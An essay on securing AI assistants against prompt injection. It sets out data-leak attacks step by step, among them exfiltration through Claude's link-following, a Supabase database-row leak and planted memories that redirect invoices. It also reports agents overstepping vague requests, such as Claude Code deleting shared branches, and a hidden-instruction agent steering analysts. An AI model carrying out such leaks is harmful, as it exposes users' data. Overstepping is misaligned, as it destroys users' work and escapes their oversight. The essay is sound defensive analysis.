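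Claude's web_fetch tool had this weakness. When Anthropic introduced the tool for developers in September 2025, it said in the documentation that Claude could not construct addresses and could fetch only those that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier search results or fetched pages. It also warned of a "residual risk" (Willison, 2025, *Claude API*). Willison saw a problem with allowing addresses supplied by the user, because many applications paste strangers' text into what the model receives as the user's message. But he thought the ban on constructed addresses blocked the most common attacks, and after testing the consumer version of Claude, he concluded that nobody could use the tool to steal data.

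Ayush Paul's July 2026 attack used Claude's permission to follow links on pages it had already fetched. He built a site with a link for each letter, leading to pages with further links. Hidden instructions gave Claude a pretext for spelling out the user's name by following the links one letter at a time. Claude kept to the rule because Paul's site supplied every address, so Claude never had to construct one. The site's logs recorded which links Claude followed and in what order, which revealed the name to Paul.

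Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting web_fetch follow links found inside pages it has fetched, according to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. An attacker can therefore no longer supply the list of links Claude chooses from. Claude can still choose which search result to open, but to exploit that, an attacker would need several of their own pages to appear in the same results, which is much harder to arrange and would yield only a few bits each time. The drawback is that Claude can't simply follow a useful link in an article it is reading.

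### Comparing the defences

A list of allowed domains is the most widely applicable of these defences. Ordinary software can enforce it whether the request comes from a tool, code or an image in a reply. It limits who receives the data but not how much the assistant can send, so one bad entry can undo it. PromptArmor advises Salesforce's customers to add each address separately and to avoid patterns that would admit any site where users can post content. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that when Salesforce began enforcing its list, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting their service. That risk gives them an incentive to approve domains generously.

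Restricting who may write an address sharply reduces how much an assistant can leak in one request, even to a hostile site, but the assistant can still leak information through which address it chooses. The restriction also doesn't stop a tool from sending data in other ways, such as a file upload. It works better combined with a restriction on which sites the assistant can reach, because an attacker then needs both a permitted site where they can receive the data and a set of prepared addresses on it.

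A content security policy is a list of allowed domains that only the browser enforces. It works for images in a reply, because the browser requests them. It has no effect on a search tool or a code container running on the developer's own servers, so it would not have stopped the Notion attack or either of Check Point's. One unsafe domain on the list can also defeat the policy. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, describes an attack that bypassed a policy through one of the few domains it allowed scripts from. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

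OpenAI's Lockdown Mode goes further by switching off many of the features that create channels. OpenAI announced this optional setting for organisations in February 2026 and released it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the setting disables tools "deterministically", meaning that no model has to judge whether a request is dangerous. It turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access and changes to outside services when these conflict with its protections.

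Web browsing still works, but only with copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. This deals with the problem of fixed links. ChatGPT can still choose among 26 links in a stored page, but no request leaves OpenAI's network, so the site's owner can't see the choice. The protection fails if OpenAI fetches a missing page whenever a user asks for it, because the owner could see that request. Relying on stored copies also means that search results may be out of date or missing.

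Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injections from reaching the model. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer, which is why The Decoder calls the setting a band-aid. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists other features that the setting doesn't change: memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, and network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, the setting doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so protection depends partly on what the administrator has enabled. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, and mentions "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" as one of the remaining risks.

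Check Point found a way around the setting through ChatGPT's web page previews, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* (November 2026). OpenAI fixed the problem on 18 September, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*.

Willison liked the design of Lockdown Mode when it reached personal accounts, because it doesn't depend on an AI that an attacker could also fool. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI comes close to agreeing in its February announcement, where it says that some features that use the network carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. But OpenAI also says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode, so most will presumably keep using ChatGPT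 with these channels open.

### Claiming that there is no channel

OpenAI's advice to administrators contains a test that is close to the definition above. It tells them not to enable an action that changes something in an app, even a trusted app, unless they can confirm that a malicious person couldn't see the effect. A developer who wanted to claim that a new feature has no outbound channel would have to apply the same test to everything the feature does, and list:

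- every request the feature can cause, including image loads, redirects, software downloads and domain lookups, whether the request comes from a tool, a code container or the user's screen
- who writes the content of each request, and how many different requests the assistant can choose between
- everyone who can observe each request, including other account holders on an approved site and other customers on shared systems
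- everything the feature can write, and who may read it later (a database entry is a channel if an outsider can read the table)
- what happens when the user clicks a link or opens a message that the assistant has produced
- which other features can run in the same session, since any of them may add a channel.

The developer would then have to test the list by watching the network. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that checking an assistant's replies for leaked data is ineffective against this kind of attack, because a tool call can send the data out while the reply looks normal. The paper measures leaks by observed network traffic instead. Watching that traffic would have revealed the domain lookups in ChatGPT, but a tester would have had to watch internal traffic as well to catch the shared clipboard.

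Few useful features would have no outbound channels. An assistant that opens live web pages always has one, because the owner of a page can at least see when it is opened. A developer could more realistically claim a limit on how much information a feature can send out. If a feature can open three pages per session, each from a fixed list of 16, its choices can reveal about 12 bits, leaving aside timing. That is enough to identify one employee in a company of 4,000, but far too little to copy a mailbox. The limit would also have to cover repeated use, because an attacker who could influence 11 such sessions could obtain a 128-bit key.

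## The Rule of Two: adding changes of state

Limiting what an assistant can send out doesn't stop it from deleting files or resigning on its user's behalf. On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule that covers this kind of harm as well as data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
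- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A state change is anything the agent writes, deletes, buys, sends or sets outside its own reply. If a task needs all three properties and can't be split across sessions with separate context windows, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

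### Harm without a leak

Property A matches the untrusted content in Willison's trifecta, but Meta has widened the other two properties. Willison welcomed this change in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because he thinks injections can do even nastier things than steal data. Meta mentions phishing messages to the user's friends and disruption of systems. The deletion commands and PayPal instructions that researchers found on live web pages are further examples.

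Suppose an assistant can read a mailbox and delete messages but has no outbound channel. It has only two of the trifecta's three elements, so it passes Willison's test, yet a hostile email could make it wipe the mailbox. Under Meta's rule, it has all three properties because deletion is a state change.

The wider property B matters just as much. An agent that browses the web and can spend the user's money, but sees no private data, already has two properties: untrusted content and an outbound channel. Counting payments as state changes doesn't add a third, because state changes and outbound communication are the same property. The agent has all three because property B also covers sensitive systems, and the payment account is one.

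### Chromium's Rule of 2

Meta modelled its rule partly on the trifecta and partly on a rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates Chromium's rule to 2019. He noted its similarity to the trifecta in August, before Meta's post.

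Unsafe languages, such as C++, allow mistakes that corrupt a program's memory, and an attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to take control. As of March 2019, about 125 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption.

The Chrome Security Team generally won't approve a code change or new feature that has all three properties. A programmer can fix this by rewriting the code in a safer language, running it in a sandbox (a process with few privileges), or having the browser check cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted organisation. Chromium exempts a few simple or heavily tested formats. The project acknowledges that some existing code breaks the rule, and prioritises preventing new violations.

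Chromium therefore has a team that can enforce its rule as a condition for launching a feature. Meta offers its version to developers as a framework, and its post mentions no reviewer who could block a launch.

### The email bot in three forms

Meta explains its rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new mail, keeps track of the inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions for the bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Meta shows how a developer could prevent this by removing any one of the properties.

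In the BC form, the bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context window. This is a much looser idea of trust than Chromium's, and a known sender's mail can still carry an attacker's instructions.

In the AC form, the bot has no access to anything sensitive, for instance because it runs in a test environment. An injection can still take control of it but can't do anything that matters. Such a bot may be useful to its developers, but it can't manage a real inbox.

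In the AB form, the bot reads all the mail but can send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Meta presents these restrictions as alternatives, but they protect against different things. A list of trusted recipients prevents the bot from forwarding the inbox to a stranger, but not from sending phishing messages to the user's friends, who would presumably be on the list. It also wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, because a CEO is a normal recipient. Someone has to check what the message says as well as where it is going.

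The AB bot can still send mail, so in practice "no more than two" often means that a developer has restricted the third property without removing it. The same is true of Meta's other examples:

- A travel assistant (AB) asks the user before it books or pays. It opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources, which is stricter than the rule Ayush Paul got around in Claude, where his own site supplied the links.
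- A research assistant (AC) fills in forms and visits arbitrary sites, using a sandboxed browser with no saved logins. It still knows whatever the user typed in the request, which may itself be private.
- An internal coding agent (BC) can change production systems, the ones a company's customers actually use. Software filters what it reads according to who wrote it, and people review data that the filter blocked by mistake.

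Counting letters is therefore only the start of a review. The reviewer also has to judge how tight each restriction is.

### Switching properties during a session

Meta lets an agent move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In its example, the agent first browses the internet without sensitive access, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate. Meta gives few details but says the aim is to stop an attack from completing the chain from A to B to C.

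The switch has to be one-way because web pages that the agent has read stay in the context window, so it still has property A after it stops browsing. Internal documents stay there too. At that point, software can reliably take away only the agent's ability to act. Meta's example mentions only communication, but the agent would have to lose its write access as well. Otherwise, a page it read at the start could make it delete an internal record at the end.

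To act again, the agent needs a new session, which helps only if the hostile text doesn't carry over, for example through memory. *Twin Agent* (2026) formalizes the problem by dividing an agent's context into a trusted region T, an untrusted region U and a history I of the agent's own reasoning and actions. The agent chooses its next action as a function π(T, U, I) of all three. Deleting the web pages would remove U, but the agent wrote part of I under their influence, so copying its notes into a new session could copy the attack too.

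In the design from *Twin Agent*, an Explore Agent reads the untrusted content and passes "bounded hints" to a Safe Agent, which takes the privileged actions. Chromium handles images in a similar way. A low-privilege process converts a complicated image file into a plain grid of pixels, and the privileged part of the browser receives only the grid. Hints are harder to make safe than pixels, because even a short, well-formed hint can be wrong in a way that helps the attacker.

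### Supabase: a write permission as an outbound channel

A single action can both change state and communicate externally. In July 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a support-ticket attack on Supabase in which the agent leaked secret tokens by adding a row to a database table. The attacker could read that row as an ordinary customer, so the agent never had to send an email or open a web page. A reviewer who considered only whether database writes could damage data would have missed the leak.

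Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that setting Supabase's MCP server to read-only removes this leg of the trifecta. According to Supabase, the server in that mode runs every query as a database user without write permission. It also disables other tools that make changes, such as deploying code or altering tables. The database rejects writes even if the injection succeeds, so the protection doesn't depend on the model.

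Supabase's server runs in read-only mode only if its address contains that setting. Supabase recommends the setting and includes it in the address that users copy from the dashboard.

Read-only mode also blocks only one way of leaking data, which is writing it to the database. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in this mode, because a hidden instruction can still make the agent retrieve customers' personal data. Only the developer sees that data if the agent has no other tools, but an agent that can also open web pages in the same session may leak it that way.

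Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content, but found that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. It said no customer had reported a data leak through the MCP server. Supabase now advises developers to use the server only with development projects that contain no real data, and to choose read-only mode if they must connect real data. In Meta's terms, it recommends removing property B or, failing that, property C.

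### Are two properties safe?

Meta's original diagram showed the three properties as overlapping circles. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reports that the centre, where all three met, was labelled "Danger" and every overlap between two circles was labelled "Safe".

Willison liked the rule a lot but soon objected that an agent that combines untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He saw no neat fix, because an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

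Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write to and communicate with any system except those that matter for its user's security. He gave the example of an agent in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but partly by definition. If B includes every system where a change could seriously hurt the user, an agent without B can't seriously hurt the user. The developer still has to decide which systems those are, and can easily get it wrong. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project reads strangers' text and adds labels. Everything it sees may be public, so a developer might well conclude that it lacks B. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the coding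 agent Cline that began with an injection in the title of a bug report. An AI agent was sorting the reports, and the attack went on to compromise Cline's production releases. An agent that can affect what users install has access to a sensitive system, even if its job is only to sort bug reports.

The reply also covers only harm to the agent's own user. Meta's research assistant can fill in forms on any website, so a hostile page might get it to post spam or abuse on other sites. This could harm other people even though the user would lose little.

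*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), published a few months before Meta's rule, sets a stricter standard. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with negative side effects on the system or its environment, whether or not the agent has private data.

Chromium's rule leads to much the same result if the language model takes the place of the unsafe programming language. A developer can replace C++ with a safer language, but no model yet reliably separates instructions from data. An agent that reads strangers' text therefore already has two of the rule's three properties, so it shouldn't have high privilege.

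Under the stricter standard, agents can no longer carry out arbitrary tasks, a limitation that *Design Patterns* accepts. Meta's rule is easier to apply when building a product, and Willison considers it the best practical advice available while there are no reliable defences. The stricter standard seems better for noticing that a new feature has changed the risk, because it flags write access as soon as the assistant also reads untrusted content, without requiring anyone to decide first whether the systems involved are sensitive.

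### The limits Meta acknowledges

Meta says that following the rule is not enough to protect against other dangers, including agents' mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges and the spread of spam. For example, its internal coding agent satisfies the rule but changes production systems with as little human intervention as possible, so a mistake could take down a company's service.

Meta also excludes the milder results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's reply, but these may lead to more serious harm. For example, an assistant that can't make payments could still present a forged invoice as genuine, and the user might pay it.

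Designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without thinking. This is a serious weakness, since only 13.6% of 1,053 testers refused a clearly dangerous command in an Anthropic study that Willison cites. Meta's claim that its framework reduces the severity of risks "deterministically" is true when software removes a permission, but not when the safeguard is a person's attention. Meta expects particular trouble with background tasks, where asking for approval may be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI agents might eventually supervise these tasks, but the protection would then depend on a model's judgement again.

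For products that combine tools from many suppliers, Meta suggests labeling tool calls with which of the three properties they involve. Software could then allow an action, block it or ask for approval according to the developer's policy. The labels would have to change with the user's settings. Supabase's server, for example, has all three properties by default but cannot write in read-only mode.

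## Irreversible actions, autonomy and human approval

Meta's rule treats all state changes alike, so an assistant that labels an email has the same property as one that wipes the mailbox. It also falls back on human approval, which people may give without thinking. Two more criteria, gravity and autonomy, help to fill these gaps. The gravity of an action depends on what is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, and how much money, effort and time that would take. Autonomy is how much an assistant does before a person checks its work.

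A feature can increase either autonomy or irreversibility without increasing the other. An agent that edits 500 files overnight has a lot of autonomy, but if the folder keeps a full version history, its owner can restore everything in the morning. An assistant that wires a deposit after the user clicks once to approve it has very little autonomy, but the money may be impossible to recover.

### What it takes to undo an action

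OpenAI was already ranking actions by severity in January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI considered both the potential harm and how easily someone could reverse it. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the agent on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of them easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

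The hardest of these errors to undo are not always the most serious. The wrong meal is hard to take back but does little harm. The reminder takes seconds to correct, but the correction helps only if the user notices the error before missing a dose.

Sending an email is close to irreversible. Some mail services hold a message for a few seconds, but after delivery the sender can only apologise or ask the recipient to delete it. The harm a mistaken email can do varies, because the same tool sends lunch invitations and resignation letters. A developer therefore can't give the tool a single risk rating and has to consider what each message says and who receives it.

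Deleting a file that has a backup is reversible if the backup is recent and the agent can't delete the backup too. Programmers usually have version control, which keeps every version they have committed to a project's history. This is partly why Claude Code, in the auto mode described earlier, can edit files inside a project without an automated check, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Version control doesn't protect uncommitted work, so a command that resets the project may be harmless when everything is committed but can wipe out any work that isn't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the automated check now takes into account whether there is uncommitted work before allowing or blocking such a command.

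The seller sets the terms for returning a refundable purchase. The buyer may have to pay for return postage and has to notice the mistake before the deadline, after which the purchase is final.

Deleting a post takes seconds but doesn't remove other people's copies. How soon someone looks at the post matters more than whether it can be deleted. If it contains a password, a few minutes online may be too long.

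Granting access is less reversible than it looks. The owner can revoke access with a click, but that doesn't recover anything the other person has already read or copied.

A reasonable test is whether the person who would bear the loss can correct the mistake before the loss occurs, without relying on someone else's goodwill. How serious a mistake is therefore depends partly on how autonomously the assistant acts, because an error that is easy to fix at first may be permanent if no one notices it until the next morning.

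Anthropic grades harm in real sessions on a single scale from 0 to 10 that combines stakes and reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single score makes incidents easy to count, but a large loss that can be restored from backup can get the same score as a smaller loss that nobody can repair.

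### Where developers draw the line

Operator prompted the user to confirm before it finalised actions that affected the outside world, such as placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI said at launch that Operator also prompted the user to take over when a site required a password or payment details. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks, including stock trades and bank transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page.

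In a test with 607 tasks, OpenAI's Operator agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are so close that OpenAI probably assumed users would catch the mistake every time Operator asked.

OpenAI kept these rules for ChatGPT agent six months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a confirmation rate of 91%, which the company considers an underestimate. The rate was higher for a short list of critical actions, at 100% for financial transactions, 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document. OpenAI evidently treated granting access as a critical action even though the owner can revoke it.

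Current products leave more of the choice to users. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow all actions. OpenAI says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include all five actions discussed above. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "allow all actions", though individual apps may offer it.

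Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser extension. In Manual mode, Claude asks before acting. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews each action, and Skip mode has no such check. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. It may not make purchases, create accounts or delete anything permanently, even if the user allows it.

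Claude in Chrome therefore can't buy shoes that the user could return, while ChatGPT may do so with approval. Sending an email is on neither of Claude's fixed lists, although it is much harder to undo than most purchases. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely when Claude sends messages in their name. Its absolute rules seem to be based more on fear of fraud and financial loss than on whether an action can be undone.

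Mistral, a French AI company, has the simplest rule. Its assistant Work asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. This rule is close to Meta's idea of a state change and leaves little room for misjudging how serious an action is. It also produces a lot of prompts, but users can turn them off for a function for the rest of the session by choosing "Always allow".

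In Claude Cowork, setting a connector tool to "Always allow" also exempts it from auto mode's screening unless the connector marks the tool as destructive, according to Anthropic. The connector's supplier therefore decides whether a dangerous tool gets checked, even though the supplier can't see what else the user has connected. Cowork still needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes files.

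### An agent that deleted shared branches

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and some incidents involve destruction nobody asked for. In an example Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program and may exist on the programmer's own computer, on a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

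In its brief account, Anthropic doesn't say how many branches disappeared or whether anyone restored them. Colleagues who still had copies could probably have put them back, so the loss may have been small.

No attacker was involved, so applying the lethal trifecta or the Rule of Two would not have revealed this risk. The user had also asked for a clean-up and was presumably entitled to delete branches. Anthropic distinguishes between an overeager agent, which understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, and one that makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as its own.

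Two studies suggest that agents easily overstep when a request is vague. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports that when one team removed one sentence about getting the user's consent from its test instructions, the share of tests in which Claude Code went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. Another team gave three coding agents 2,208 vague requests about managing software systems. The agents crossed at least one limit in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, and warnings about the consequences made little difference. The researchers chose vague requests on purpose, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

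### What 1,053 testers approved

Asking the user should catch many of these mistakes, if the user reads the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and attributes much of this to habit. People who see too many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem usually called approval fatigue. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to plant a command they should refuse.

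Anthropic did this in the study mentioned earlier, published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through an unnamed research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

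Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Willison pointed to the other 11%, the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. The testers refused only six of these, so adding one tester as a second reviewer would have reduced the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers had caught these commands at their overall rate, they would have refused about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

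The 11% is a share of dangerous commands, not of sessions. If a company's agents attempted 100 such commands in a year, auto mode would let 11 through, compared with 86 for reviewers like these testers. The harm would depend on what those 11 commands did. Deleting files with good backups would take a few afternoons to fix, but if one command published the customer database, blocking the other 89 would not make up for it.

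The 11% figure may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used, and if there were only a dozen, one or two of them could account for much of the figure. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas deleting old branches is dangerous only if the user didn't mean it. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

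The study has other limits. Anthropic makes auto mode and published the results in the announcement that made it the default on several plans, so it had an interest in the result. Anthropic reported only how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped, and a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Auto mode probably didn't do this, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real ones.

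It is also unclear how well the testers represent people working on their own projects. They had no code of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Someone responsible for a company's live database might be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real projects when it looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or safer tasks.

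People may still be good at some kinds of review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those rejections must be about taste, but people are evidently reading the plans. This suggests asking for approval less often and on larger decisions. It may also explain why Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

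Even a careful reviewer may rely too much on the agent's own account. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 analysts worked with Claude Code, which had secret instructions to favour one of two reasonable methods at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected without any influence. Since both methods were reasonable, agreeing did no harm, but a reviewer who defers this readily may also accept a bad reason for a deletion. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the input to auto mode's check so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved.

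### When nobody is there to ask

Developers increasingly market assistants as tools that users don't need to watch. Anthropic says Cowork users can describe an outcome and "step away", and scheduled tasks start without them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows no permission prompts when it runs a scheduled task in the company's cloud. Users can configure the prompts for tasks on their own computers, but a task that needs permission overnight waits until someone answers.

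claudefa.st, an independent guide to Claude Code, suggests running a new task once while watching and choosing "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs don't stall. This moves the approval to a time before the user can know what they are approving. Someone who allows the "send email" tool on Monday has seen Monday's message. On Thursday the agent uses the same permission to send a message that nobody has read, possibly after reading a hostile email that arrived overnight.

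Watch mode can't work in an unattended run, because it is meant to stop the agent when the user leaves. Yet OpenAI lists it among ChatGPT agent's safeguards on the same help page that describes recurring tasks. A scheduled run that reaches a site requiring supervision must either stop there or continue unsupervised. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes agents that run on schedules and ask for approval "when needed", but someone has to be available to answer.

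When Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user normally has to decide what happens next. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, it ends the run because there is nobody to ask. This is safer, but it leaves the work unfinished, which gives users a reason to approve more in advance.

Checking the result in the morning is a poor substitute for human approval during the run. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) planted hostile content in office tasks and tested 20 combinations of agent software and model on them, with software handling the permission prompts. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, and in 4,344 of those the agent also completed its assigned task. A user who saw only the finished document would have had no sign of trouble in 97% of the unsafe runs. Every task contained an attack, so these numbers don't measure how often unattended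 runs go wrong in ordinary use.

A developer can keep some human control by limiting what an unattended run can finish. The agent could leave emails as drafts, move files to the trash without emptying it, and fill a shopping basket without paying. It would still have a lot of autonomy, but a person would have to approve its most serious actions. Approval fatigue may return if that person finds 60 drafts in the morning.

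### Scales of autonomy

The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted at MIT, grades autonomy by the user's role. It assigns ChatGPT agent three levels: L2 because the agent and user can hand control back and forth, L3 because the agent can ask for feedback, and L4 because it sometimes carries on if the user doesn't reply.

The vendors' permission settings also grade autonomy, but by which actions the assistant can take without asking. OpenAI's "allow low-risk actions" setting gives the assistant more freedom where a mistake would matter less. The index's levels don't make this distinction, so an agent that goes ahead without an answer is rated L4 whether it is renaming a file or selling a house.

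The two approaches also treat automated checks differently. In Claude in Chrome, the user has little to do in either Auto or Skip mode, so a scale based on the user's role would rate them similarly. Anthropic treats them as very different because software reviews every action in Auto mode and none in Skip mode. If autonomy means how much happens before a person looks, both modes are highly autonomous, and the check reduces risk without reducing autonomy. Meta's rule allows a reliable check in place of a person, but it's unclear whether one that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands is reliable enough.

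Neither kind of scale measures how long an agent runs or how many actions it takes, so two products could have the same level even if one works for five minutes and the other all night. A developer assessing a new feature would learn more by recording the longest time it lets the assistant run without human input and the most serious action the assistant could complete in that time.

A change of default can raise autonomy without adding any capability. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The assistant can reach the same data and use the same tools, so its results under the trifecta and the Rule of Two don't change. People who used to approve each action will now review far fewer. They may well be safer if they were approving nearly everything anyway, but the figures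 Anthropic published to support auto mode come only from Claude Code.

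## Memory across sessions

The Rule of Two counts an agent's properties one session at a time, which works only if nothing carries over between sessions. Kim and colleagues distinguish agents with no memory, agents whose memory lasts for one session, and agents whose memory persists across sessions. The last kind doesn't meet that condition, because a web page that an agent read last month can affect what it does today.

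### What assistants store

ChatGPT keeps a list of saved facts. The model adds to it by calling a memory tool, for example when the user mentions an allergy, and the product puts the whole list into the context window of later chats. Mem0, a memory system for developers, instead runs a separate program that monitors each conversation and selects what to keep. Mem0 later retrieves the items closest in meaning to the user's new question. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) describes both designs.

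Some agents keep their memory in files they can rewrite. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. According to Li, Shu and colleagues in *ASTELD* (2026), it has one file for its personality and rules of behaviour and another for what it has learned.

A user can ask an assistant to remember something, but strangers can also cause it to store things. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes:

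- A document tells the agent outright to remember something.
- The agent has standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant, and a stranger's claim seems relevant.
- The agent summarises a long session to save space, and the summary keeps a claim that the stranger repeated often enough.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the stranger suggested.

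The stranger doesn't need access to the memory for any of these, only a way to get text in front of the agent.

### Two sessions that each pass

Memory adds to the private data that an attack can steal, as in the leak through Claude's web_fetch tool. Gemini consulted users' search history to personalise its answers. In April 2025 the security company Tenable (2025) reported that an attacker could put a prompt in that history and make Gemini leak the user's location and saved personal details. Google rolled back the vulnerable model.

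Memory also carries untrusted content into later sessions, so an assistant can meet the three conditions of the trifecta in different sessions. Suppose that in the first session, a user asks an assistant with an empty memory to read a web page about invoicing. Hidden text on the page makes the assistant save a note that the user's accountant has a new email address. This session passes the Rule of Two because it has untrusted input and a state change (the saved note) but no private data.

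A week later, in session two, the user asks the assistant to send the quarter's invoices to the accountant. The assistant now has access to private data in the inbox and can send mail, but it opens only messages from a few trusted colleagues, so this session also passes the trifecta test. The address saved in its memory as the accountant's is the attacker's, and the assistant sends the invoices there.

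*MemHarmBench* (2026) tests agents on similar attacks. In one, an imported note instructs the agent to name a certain company in future expense summaries. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent completes it but names that company as the recipient instead of the correct one.

Under Meta's rule, the saved note itself seems to count as untrusted input, so session two would have all three properties after all. A reviewer who looked only at what session two can open would miss this. To catch it, the reviewer has to treat a session as exposed to untrusted input if any session that wrote to its memory was exposed. A single visit to a web page then exposes every later session that shares the memory.

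A strict reviewer might find all three properties without a second session. If the product loads saved personal facts into every chat, a chat that reads a web page and can save a memory already has all three. Nearly every assistant that combines browsing with this kind of memory would then fail the rule, unless its developer kept separate memories for different kinds of work.

### Attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

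OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, Johann Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, calling it a model safety issue rather than a security concern.

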